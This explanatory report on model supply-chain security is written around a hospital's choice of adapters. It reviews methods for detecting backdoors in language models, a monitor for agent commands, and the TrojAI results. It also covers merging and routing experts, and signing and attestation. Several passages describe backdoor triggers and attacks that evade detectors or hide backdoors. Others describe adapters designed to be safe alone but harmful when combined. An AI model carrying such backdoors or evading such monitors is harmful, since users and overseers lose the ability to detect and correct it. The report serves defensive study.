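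These scores only rank groups of prompts, so they can't be converted into a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Some group will rank first even for a clean model, and a person has to decide whether it means anything. The researchers also made sure the list included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A hospital that can't guess what the trigger might be can't be sure its own list includes anything close to it.

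They also considered an attacker who knows the method, but not the tester's prompts, and trains the suspect model to keep its representations close to the public model's. They report that this attacker couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is a better result than most detectors achieve, but it covers only one kind of attack, which the defence's inventors chose.

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The tester needs the weights of the suspect model, its base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's shows what fine-tuning changed. For each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a program then measures how strongly that change affects the way early layers process the token.

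The raw measurements are almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. The program therefore compares the suspect's value for each token with the values in the clean models:

z = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation

If a token has a value of 9 in the suspect, and the clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8. A token with a higher value of 12 has a z of only 0.5 if the clean average is 11.5 and the standard deviation is 1. In one experiment the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the program ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

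The program found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of six clean models. Six is a small sample. A test that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean models would still clear all six about 18 percent of the time. The 14 backdoors were in two models with around 360 million weights each, less than a twentieth of the size of the hospital's. Model size seems to matter for this kind of method. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones in models with 1.5 billion weights, but in models with 7 billion it scored only 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

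Khilar also attacked the method, and two of the attacks defeated it. One avoided the layers that the program reads and disguised the gap, and the program found none of 16 backdoors. The other trained the model to keep its score on the detection test low. The program again found nothing, although the trigger still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker has read the paper.

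Pallakonda and colleagues tested a simpler comparison of weights, which measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model from its base. Their backdoored models had moved 2.2 times as far as clean ones at the smaller model size and 1.5 times as far at the larger. But the tester has to train the clean model, using the same recipe as the suspect model. A large hub could have the resources to do this, but it would still depend on the publisher to describe the recipe truthfully, and the researchers haven't tested how much an inaccurate description would matter.

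### Watching what an agent does

A backdoor in an agent can do damage only through the agent's actions, and the user can check each one before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that needs no access to the agent's model. A small classifier sorts every command the agent tries to run into safe, doubtful or critical. A language model then uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies each critical command.

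On 10,007 commands, the small classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35 percent of legitimate commands. Adding the language model as a second check reduced that share to 1.73 percent, and the monitor still caught every malicious upload. With both checks, the monitor delayed each command by half a second on average.

The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload. A monitor might miss a subtler command or one designed to evade it, and the experiment didn't test the latter. Monitoring commands also wouldn't help with a model that only gives advice, because a wrong dose in a sentence isn't a command. For agents, though, monitoring has an important advantage over the other methods, because it works regardless of what the trigger is or how well the attacker has hidden it in the weights.

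Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors. The larger backdoored model and its clean counterpart scored within 0.3 points of each other on TruthfulQA. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the backdoored models scored better than the clean ones. The table compares the methods that did detect the backdoors.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms | Attacker who knew the method |
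|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-input loop | Questions and answers | 5 of 6 models | 2, or none with shorter loops | Not part of the experiment |
| High temperature | Weights, and a way to recognise the bad command | All 6 versions of one backdoor | 0 in 12,000 answers | Extra training weakened the signal |
| Matching representations | Weights and a public model | Relevant prompts ranked well above chance in 8 models | No rate, because it only ranks prompts | Held against one attack |
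| Reading the trigger from weights | Weights, base model and about 5 clean relatives | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 models | Failed against two attacks |
| Distance from the base model | Base model and training recipe | Both model sizes | Too few clean models to say | Not part of the experiment |
| Command monitor | The agent's commands | Every copy of one command | 1.73% of legitimate commands | Not part of the experiment |

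Pallakonda and colleagues also warn about quantised copies. Whoever makes a 4-bit version can alter the weights as freely as the original publisher could, and many people run only that version. This gives the clinic another reason to test its own copy.

### Results of the TrojAI programme

The people who invented these detectors also tested them, mostly on backdoors they had made themselves. More independent evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Several teams built detectors, and separate evaluators, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran them on models the teams had never seen.

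Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar clean models to compare, but on large, complex models a backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

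Detectors often did well only on the kind of model they were built for. The evaluators took detectors from three rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on its own round but poorly on the others, while another team's later entries worked on some earlier models. All three rounds used image classifiers, and moving a method from images to language took the teams a great deal of extra work.

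Clean models also complicate detection, because they can contain accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. The tuberculosis model's reliance on a scanner label is one example. Reese and colleagues call such faults "natural Trojans". In one clean classifier of satellite photographs, the error rate for military facilities was significantly different in pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. A user whose detector flagged that model would have found a real weakness, but would be wrong to accuse the author of planting it.

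The report's most pessimistic assessment is of large language models, which it calls a security crisis. It describes traditional detection methods as obsolete because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Some results look better. Hasan and Hossain describe BAIT, a detector that topped the leaderboard in one TrojAI round for language models. It searches for the text a backdoor produces rather than for the trigger. In tests on 153 language models, its average score was 0.98, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98 percent of the time. But Hasan and Hossain note that an attacker who knows about BAIT can get around it.

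### Why most alarms on a hub would be false

Backdoor detectors on a hub face the same problem as scanners for malicious files, because backdoored models are probably rare too. Nobody knows how rare, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose a hub holds 3,273,389 models, about as many as Hugging Face did in November 2026, and 1 in 10,000 has a backdoor. Suppose also that a detector catches 95 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones.

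| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | about 311 | about 16 | about 327 |
| Clean | about 163,650 | about 3,109,410 | about 3,273,060 |

Only one alarm in 527 would be correct. If π is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Catching every backdoor would add only 16 true alarms, so lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than improving detection. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 clean models, and confirming a rate that low would require testing it on tens of thousands of clean models.

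The hub could run a second detector on the flagged models. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 295 backdoored models and 8,180 clean ones would still be flagged, so 3.5 percent of the alarms would be correct. A third such detector would raise this to about 41 percent. In practice, a clean model with a strong natural shortcut might trigger all three.

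The same detector is much more useful to someone who already has reason to be suspicious. Suppose the hospital is considering an adapter from a new account with no history, and that 1 in 10 such adapters has a backdoor. Among 1,000 such adapters, the detector would flag 95 backdoored ones and 45 clean ones, so 68 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A false alarm also does less harm to the hospital than to a hub. If a hub removed every flagged model, it would punish more than 160,000 innocent publishers. With 20 clean adapters to choose from and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the hospital would lose about one and could use another. A missed backdoor is much more serious for the hospital than a false alarm, and the 95 percent detection rate would apply only to attackers who hadn't prepared for the test.

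## How are experts from different authors combined, and does their safety survive?

Users can combine experts by merging their weights, attaching several adapters to one base model, or using a router to select experts for each input. Combinations of individually safe experts have mostly stayed safe in tests. But researchers have built components that pass safety tests separately and fail them when combined, so the hospital has to test its three adapters together as well as individually.

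### Models built like open-source software

In 2023, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel proposed in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that large communities should build models together. He argued that popular models hardly ever change after release. People use the same version until someone publishes a better model, which only a few rich organisations can afford to do. By contrast, volunteers have made thousands of corrections to the Python programming language since its first release.

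Raffel listed what a community would need before it could treat models this way. Programmers send each other small edits to code, but ordinary training changes every weight in a model, so contributors need small updates such as adapters. They also need a way to merge changes that two people have made separately. Maintainers need tests to decide which changes to accept, but testing a model is difficult because its answers are seldom simply correct or incorrect. Users should also be able to see from the version number how much a model has changed. A "patch" release, for instance, would alter only some weights and come with a guarantee of no significant loss of performance on supported tasks.

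A hub already stores adapters and records their base models. A library of experts would add a fixed version of one base model, a method for combining contributions (usually a router), and tests of the combined system. On an ordinary hub, users have to supply these themselves. Raffel's article discusses contributions that make a model worse by accident, but not contributors who intend harm.

### Merging by task arithmetic

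*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) describes a way to merge models that share a base. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and θᵢ the weights of a model fine-tuned from it. The difference between them, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, is called a task vector. The merged model's weights are:

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ

The number λᵢ sets how much of each change to include. Suppose the base model has only three weights, and the hospital merges its medical model with the volunteer's German one.

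| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Medical model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| German model | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Medical task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| German task vector | 0 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Merged, both λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Merged, both λ = 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

With both λ at 1, the merged model keeps the medical change to the first weight and the German change to the second. The two changes to the third weight cancel out, so both skills may suffer. Some merging methods reduce this interference by choosing one direction for each weight and ignoring changes in the opposite direction. With both λ at 0.5, the result is the plain average of the two models.

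The merged model is the same size as each parent and takes no longer to run. Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a behaviour. For example, someone can make a base model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting vector from the base model.

### Combining adapters and routing inputs

A merged model uses the same mixture of skills for every question. If the hospital keeps its adapters separate, it can change the mixture each time. For a weight matrix W and adapters BᵢAᵢ, the combined matrix is:

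W + Σᵢ gᵢBᵢAᵢ

Each number gᵢ, called a gate, sets the strength of one adapter. If the gates are fixed, the hospital can merge the adapters by adding them to W once. If a router sets the gates for each input, the same adapters can combine in many ways. Storage is not a great obstacle, since with the matrix sizes used earlier, 100 adapters would add about 13.1 million numbers per matrix, fewer than the 16.8 million in W itself.

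A router usually gives each expert a score and converts the scores into gates using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If the cardiology adapter scores 2 and the German adapter scores 1, their gates are 0.73 and 0.27. If, for one input, W produces 5, the cardiology adapter 2 and the German adapter 1, the combined output is 5 + (0.73 × 2) + (0.27 × 1) = 6.73.

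A router can choose an expert once for a whole question or again for every token. For a German question about a heart drug, a router that picks one adapter per question can use the German adapter or the cardiology adapter, but not both. A router that picks one per token can use the cardiology adapter for the drug's name and the German adapter for the grammar around it. Many token-level routers also choose separately in each layer of the network.

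Yadav, Raffel and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Model MoErging*, organise several dozen methods for reusing experts that contributors trained independently. The name combines "merging" with MoE, short for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to some of many sub-networks. In an ordinary mixture of experts, one team trains all the parts together. The survey sorts methods by these choices, among others:

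| Choice | Options | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How authors train experts | Normally, or with extra steps for the router | Extra steps rule out most adapters already on hubs |
| Experts' training data | Private or shared | Hospitals can rarely share patient records |
| Data for the router | Experts' data, the user's task, general data, or none | The user may have few labelled examples |
| How often the router chooses | Per task, per input or per token | Frequent choices allow finer mixtures |
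| Where it chooses | Once for the model, or in each part | Separate choices multiply the combinations |
| Experts used at once | Some or all | Using more takes more computation |
| How experts combine | Mix their outputs, mix their weights, or use only one | Mixing weights makes a new component |

AdapterFusion, an early method, uses a large set of labelled examples of the user's task to learn how to mix the outputs of all the adapters. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of 16 language tasks. Other methods need no examples from the user. Yadav and colleagues found that papers on these methods seldom compare their results with one another, and that their experiments differ too much for readers to compare them. It is therefore hard to say which method is best.

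### A routed library of 256 adapters

In *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024) tested a method that needs only the adapter from its author. They trained one small LoRA adapter for each of 256 language tasks, first on Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, and then on Mistral-7B.

The Arrow router uses an adapter's weights to find which inputs the adapter affects most. For each adapter in each layer, it finds the unit vector v that the matrix BA stretches the most. For a token with representation h, the adapter's score is |v · h|, the size of h's component along v. If h is (3, 4), an adapter whose v is (0.6, 0.8) scores 5, and one whose v is (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Arrow keeps the highest-scoring adapters and converts their scores into gates. It needs no training and no data from the adapters' authors.

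The researchers then measured average accuracy on ten tasks outside the training collection, including common-sense questions and programming.

| System | Phi-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.8% | 59.5% |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| 256 separate adapters, averaged equally | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| 256 separate adapters, routed by Arrow | 66.6% | 64.4% |
| 10 adapters for groups of similar tasks, averaged equally | 67.1% | 64.6% |
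| 10 adapters for groups of similar tasks, routed by Arrow | 67.4% | 63.9% |

With Arrow, the separately trained adapters did slightly better than a single adapter trained on all the data. That is encouraging for a library whose authors can't share data. Training one adapter for each group of similar tasks worked better still, but it requires pooling the data within each group. Routing helped much less with ten adapters than with 256, and it slightly lowered Mistral's score.

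These adapters are much more uniform than those in a public library would be. One team trained them all on the same base model with the same settings, and had no reason to sabotage any of them. The ten tasks measure ability, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

Arrow's mixing also creates terms that no author trained. Ostapenko and colleagues average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and then multiply the results, instead of adding up the products BᵢAᵢ. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3 in one adapter and B = 4 and A = 1 in the other. With gates of 0.5, adding the products gives (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 4) = 5. Averaging first gives B = 3 and A = 2, whose product is 6. Of that 6, 3.5 comes from multiplying one author's B by the other author's A, and testing either adapter alone would never exercise those mixed terms.

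### FlexOlmo

Some organisations have useful data that they can't share. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, lets each of them train an expert on its own computers and contribute only the weights (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025).

The institute first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. In each layer, the attention part is followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A data owner copies the public model, adds a second feed-forward network to every layer, and trains these networks on private data alongside the original ones, leaving the public weights unchanged. Because all the new networks learn to work with the same public model, they are easier to combine later.

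In the finished model, each layer has the public network and one network from each owner. For a token with representation x, the output is:

y = Σᵢ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the sum includes only the experts with the highest router scores r(x). Each score is the product of x and that expert's own list of numbers. The expert's owner calculates a starting list from samples of the private documents and adjusts it during training. To assemble the router, the organiser only has to stack the owners' lists, so nobody needs access to all the data.

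Shi and colleagues tried this with seven datasets, including news, computer code, academic papers and Reddit posts. They simulated the owners and trained every expert themselves. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion at a time. Its average score on a range of tests was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining experts. The paper reports an average gain of 41 percent over the public model, but an increase from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24 percent.

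Much of this success comes from the training rules. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score was 46.7 before any extra training of the router. The score fell to 38.8 when owners trained their experts without the public network alongside, not far above the public model's 36.9. An open library would therefore have to reject many good experts because their owners followed different training rules.

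FlexOlmo also lets a user remove an expert. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. The remaining experts had not been trained on the news data, so removing the news expert removed the data's influence. This would be useful to the hospital if it later found a fault in one contribution. With a merged model, it would need the original task vector to subtract, or would have to repeat the merge without the faulty contribution.

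Sharing weights can still reveal some of the data behind them. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted a document as recovered if any of ten attempts nearly reproduced what followed. They recovered 1.6 percent of the documents from the mathematics expert, 0.7 percent from FlexOlmo with that expert included, and 0.1 percent from a public model that had never seen them. At the 0.7 percent rate, about 70 of every 10,000 patient records would be recovered. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much a model can reveal about any one record.

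*FlexMoRE* (2026) describes a version of FlexOlmo that replaces full-size experts with low-rank ones, similar to LoRA adapters. It matched or outperformed FlexOlmo on most tests and used a third of the memory.

### Adding a safety expert

FlexOlmo combines experts in the early stage of training, when a model mostly gains knowledge. Its tests covered knowledge, reasoning, writing, mathematics and code, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to later training, when a model learns to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests.

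BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) starts with a finished chat model of 7 billion weights and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. FlexOlmo's rule of keeping all the shared weights fixed didn't work here. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no such training, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a request to a tool. Letting the relevant shared weights change raised the score to 46.4. The shared weights therefore end up different in each expert, and the organiser averages them. The organiser then trains the router on a small sample of data from every subject, so contributors still have to share some data.

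| System | Average of seven areas | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 51.3 |
| Safety expert with the original model | 35.6 | 94.6 |
| BAR, all experts | 49.1 | 94.0 |
| Weight merging, without the early training stage | 36.9 | 78.5 |
| Weight merging, with the early training stage | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| Retraining one model on everything | 50.5 | 90.4 |

The combined system kept nearly all of the safety expert's score. Retraining a single model on all the data gave slightly better results overall but a lower safety score. Morrison and colleagues suggest that when one model learns every subject in turn, later training in mathematics and code can undo some of its earlier safety training.

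Plain merging did much worse. The "early training stage" in the table means extra training on large amounts of text about one subject, which moves the experts' weights far apart. Averaging those weights produced a model that hardly worked. Task arithmetic is therefore reasonable for lightly fine-tuned models that share a base, but a collection of heavily trained experts needs a router.

BAR's safety score also depends on how many experts process each token. It was 94.0 with all five (the four new experts and the original model) and 94.5 with four, but 86.5 with one. A clinic that used fewer experts to save computing power might weaken the model's refusals without changing any weights. Training data also affected safety. A mathematics expert trained only on mathematics scored 43.2, below the original model's 51.3, while one also trained on general conversations scored 72.7.

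These results show that a combined model can remain safe when one team trains all the experts, includes one for safety, and has data from every subject for the router. A library with many independent authors might meet none of those conditions.

### Safe separately, unsafe together

A neural network can respond to two changes together in a way that it doesn't respond to either alone. Take one unit in a network that adds up its inputs to get s and outputs:

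max(0, s − 1.5)

The unit outputs 0 until s passes 1.5. Suppose its output makes the model more likely to give dangerous advice, and that two adapters each add 1 to s. With either adapter alone, s is 1 and the output is 0. With both, s is 2 and the output is 0.5. A tester who examined each adapter separately would see no effect from this unit, however many questions they asked.

If the unit output s unchanged, the adapters' combined effect would be the sum of their separate effects, and testing each adapter alone would be enough. But a network made only of such units could do little more than a single layer, so every useful network contains thresholds or something similar. Whether a combination is safe also depends on the strength of the gates, because with both at 0.5, s is only 1 and the harmful output disappears.

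Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A library of 100 experts has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If each safety test took five minutes on one machine, testing all the pairs would take about 17 days, and all the groups of three about a year and a half. A router that picks four of these experts for each token can choose from 3,921,225 groups, and it may pick a different group in every layer.

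### Measurements of merged models

In 2024, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* that common merging methods pass on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. If one of the original models readily answers harmful requests, the merged model may too. Testing each model before merging could catch this problem.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models altered so that each still refuses harmful requests but the merged model does not, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. Across nine language models and four merging methods, the paper reports harmful response rates of up to 85.4 percent after merging. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a similar effect with adapters that are harmless individually and cause harm only in a particular combination. The prompt needs no special trigger, so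 backdoor detectors that search each adapter for one could miss the danger.

In both cases, researchers designed the components to fail together. Ordinary merges seem much safer. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of ten merged models, one for each possible pair of five specialised models. Given a standard list of harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them, the merged models complied with almost none. They had inherited their refusals from base models that also refused, so this result is weak evidence about merges with an unsafe parent. A list of obviously harmful requests may also miss smaller changes. *AlignMerge* (2025) gives examples of simple merges whose answers weren't toxic enough for a filter to block but had drifted from those of the safety-trained model.

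Merging can also dilute safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports an experiment that merged two chat models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, each with its own base model. As the base model's share increased, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the base model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

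The paper argues that such a mixture is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download, and so adds no new risk. Its measurements are consistent with that for these two families, but they don't prove it for every mixture, since a network with thresholds can behave unlike either parent. The argument also wouldn't reassure the hospital, because its doctors would compare the mixture with the chat model they used before, which was safer.

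### Merging to restore safety

The same dilution can help if the other model is safer. The base models in the Gemma and Qwen experiment lacked the safety training of chat models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) instead took models already trained to refuse, fine-tuned them for particular tasks, and merged each one with the version from before fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task. It also required no new safety data, which is useful because companies seldom release their original safety data.

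The hospital could do this with its medical model if the parent was a chat model with good refusals. If the parent was an untrained base model, it could borrow safety from a relative. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* describes MergeAlign, which adds two task vectors to a shared base:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ(subject) + λ₂τ(safety)

MergeAlign combines a subject vector from an expert model with a safety vector from a general chat model that has the same base. In tests on Llama 3 models for medicine and finance, it made the experts considerably safer with little or no loss on tests of their subject. Hammoud and colleagues instead generated examples of safe answers and used them to choose how much of each model to include.

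All of these methods require a compromise over how much to merge. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that subtracting a bias aggressively often makes a model less fluent and less capable, while cautious merging may leave too much of the bias in place. The survey also warns that anyone can subtract a safety vector instead of adding it. It calls medical merging an open problem because a medical model must be factually accurate and express the right amount of doubt, as well as refuse harmful requests. A merged model that passes every refusal test could still be overconfident about a diagnosis.

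Merging may also weaken a backdoor. In the example with the threshold of 1.5, suppose a planted change adds 2 to s whenever the trigger appears, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the hospital averages this model with a clean one that adds nothing, s falls to 1 and the unit outputs 0. Ansh Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging backdoored language models with others of the same architecture made the backdoors much less effective, even when the other models weren't entirely clean.

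A hospital shouldn't rely on averaging as a defence. An author who expects people to merge the model can plant a larger change to compensate. If the change added 4 instead of 2, averaging would leave s at 2, and the backdoor would still work. Routing dilutes the change even less, because a router that picks one expert for a token uses that expert at full strength.

### Testing the combination in use

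The number of possible combinations is a much bigger problem for a library than for one hospital. A hospital with three adapters has only seven combinations: each adapter alone, three pairs, and all three together. It could test all seven at the gate strengths its router normally produces, and set the router to refuse anything untested. It should also record which experts the router picks for each question, so staff can trace a bad answer to the components involved.

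Replacing one expert means repeating the tests, even if the new one is better. BAR's safety score rose from 92.9 to 94.0 when Morrison and colleagues improved its mathematics expert, and fell from 94.3 to 94.0 when they improved its code expert. These changes are small and may be partly chance, but nobody could have predicted their size or direction by testing the new expert alone. If the hospital adds a fourth adapter, it will have 15 combinations instead of seven, and testing the new adapter alone will cover only one of the eight new combinations.

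## What do signatures, bills of materials and documentation laws prove?

The hospital's test results apply only to the exact files it tested, so it needs to know that it is still running those files and where they came from. A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since a particular identity signed it, but not that the model is safe or that the publisher trained it as described. Signed records of each training step can support claims about training, but only for users who trust the hardware and the organisations behind the records. A bill of materials is only as reliable as the person or program that filled it in. European law now requires some developers to document their models, but it exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes one.

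### Signing a folder of files

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to sign a model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published the standard, and the four authors work for Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Signing works as follows:

1. A program calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
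2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
4. The program saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

The hospital's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The check fails if an outsider has replaced the weights or edited a chat template. But a publisher who makes such a change, as the uploader of the "uncensored" models did in November 2026, can sign the new version so that it passes.

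A signature connects the files to a key, but the user still has to connect the key to a publisher. The standard lets publishers use certificates issued by a company, certificates they issue to themselves, or bare keys. If the public key for a bare-key signature is on the same web page as the model, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both.

Publishers can also use Sigstore, a free signing service, so they don't have to guard a key for years. According to *Sentry* (2025), Sigstore identifies signers through OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It then issues a certificate that ties the login to the signature. To verify a model, users must enter the identity and login provider they expect, according to the instructions in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. This step matters because the account Open-OSS could have put its own valid signature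 on its fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The check would have failed only for users who entered OpenAI's identity.

### Public logs of signatures

An attacker who steals a publisher's login can sign files in the publisher's name. A transparency log, which is a public list of signatures, makes this easier to notice. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without leaving evidence.

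Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. In a log with four entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and hashes those two new results to get a single "root". Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who kept the old root can tell that the operator has rewritten the log. The operator can also prove that the first entry is in the log by supplying only the hash of the second entry and the combined hash of the other two. With about a million entries, a proof takes 20 hashes.

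Sigstore's log records identities along with signatures, and the user's software checks it when verifying a signature. A publisher can monitor the log for signatures it didn't make. The log can't stop a thief from signing a bad model, and it helps detect the signature only if someone is monitoring it.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Nvidia is the clearest example of a publisher that signs models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites its NGC catalogue as an example of model signing in use. HiddenLayer, which helped to write the signing standard, reports that NGC and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Hugging Face relies mainly on scanning. Digregorio and colleagues found that, of the hubs they compared, only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures, and the measures they name are all scans of uploaded files.

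Nobody seems to have measured how many users verify signatures, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. The common patterns that Nguyen and colleagues found in developers' code did not include checking that a file was the expected one.

Signatures also take more work when a model has many authors. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that checking signatures one after another takes time in proportion to the number of signers, and that some commercial models involve dozens of parties. Every fine-tuned version needs a new signature because its weights are different.

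### Recording how a model was trained

A signature on the finished weights contains no evidence about training. To provide that evidence, someone has to sign an attestation, a statement that a certain step produced a certain file. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a system that creates attestations as the work happens. This system is unrelated to the Model Atlas described earlier.

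Suppose the hospital group rents a cloud company's computers to fine-tune its medical model. Software from Atlas hashes the base model and the medical textbooks as they enter the system. It records the settings and weight changes during training, then hashes the new model and signs the whole record. The record includes the hash of each input's attestation, so a user can follow the chain back from the medical model to the base model and beyond. A public log stores the attestations and the hashes that users should expect.

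A dishonest cloud company might try to sign a false record. To prevent this, Atlas runs the training inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor isolates even from the computer's owner. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the result with a key the owner can't extract. Atlas can use Intel's version (TDX) or AMD's (SEV-SNP).

The user must therefore trust the chip maker instead of the cloud company. Spoczynski and colleagues assume the hardware works correctly and has no known vulnerabilities. They also trust whoever runs the log and whoever checks the attestations. They leave out physical attacks on the machines and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

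In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 percent overhead to training. The tests fine-tuned an older language model, BERT, and a model that ranks search results. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. The overhead for large models is harder to predict because they train on graphics chips (GPUs), and support for attesting what happens on GPUs was still limited. Atlas protects data transfers between the main processor and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues expect fuller coverage only as newer GPU technology arrives.

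Even a perfect record doesn't show whether the training data was safe. If someone poisoned the textbooks before they reached the system, Atlas would record the hash of the poisoned textbooks without any warning. An investigator could later use that hash to find every model trained on them.

### How far proofs of training have come

Erfan and colleagues describe three other research systems that produce similar evidence. AIBoMGen writes and signs a list of datasets, settings and file hashes during training. Laminator uses trusted hardware to back up claims on a model card, and AICert uses it to tie a model to its training configuration and the hashes of its data. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite an experiment that fine-tuned language models such as Llama 2 inside trusted hardware, with less than 10 percent overhead.

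A developer could instead offer proof that doesn't depend on special hardware. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof-of-learning", in which the developer saves the weights at many points during training and a verifier repeats a few of the steps between them. The verifier has to allow for small differences, because the same step can give slightly different weights on different machines. Other researchers soon found ways to use that allowance to forge proofs.

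Researchers have built working prototypes and tested them mostly on fine-tuning. None appears to have covered the original training of a large language model, which can take thousands of GPUs. A hospital could reasonably ask a group that fine-tuned a small adapter for an attestation, but it is unlikely to get one for the base model.

### What a bill of materials contains

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for a machine-readable bill of materials, began as inventories of ordinary software and now have fields for AI. A CycloneDX file can give a model's name, version, supplier and licence, link to its datasets and source code, and describe its training settings, test results, limitations and ethical risks. SPDX has similar fields, plus one for energy use.

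Software can fill in a model's name, file hashes and licence label by reading the repository, and a training program can add the datasets and settings. A person still has to describe the model's limitations.

Erfan and colleagues' figures for individual fields, given earlier, came from a generator made by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The generator also scores each bill of materials out of 100. The average was 54.31, and none scored above 68.7.

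| Part of the bill | Points available | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Basic identity, including the licence | 20 | 81.75% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% |
| Purpose, supplier and similar facts | 20 | 40.00% |
| Model card contents | 30 | 19.51% |

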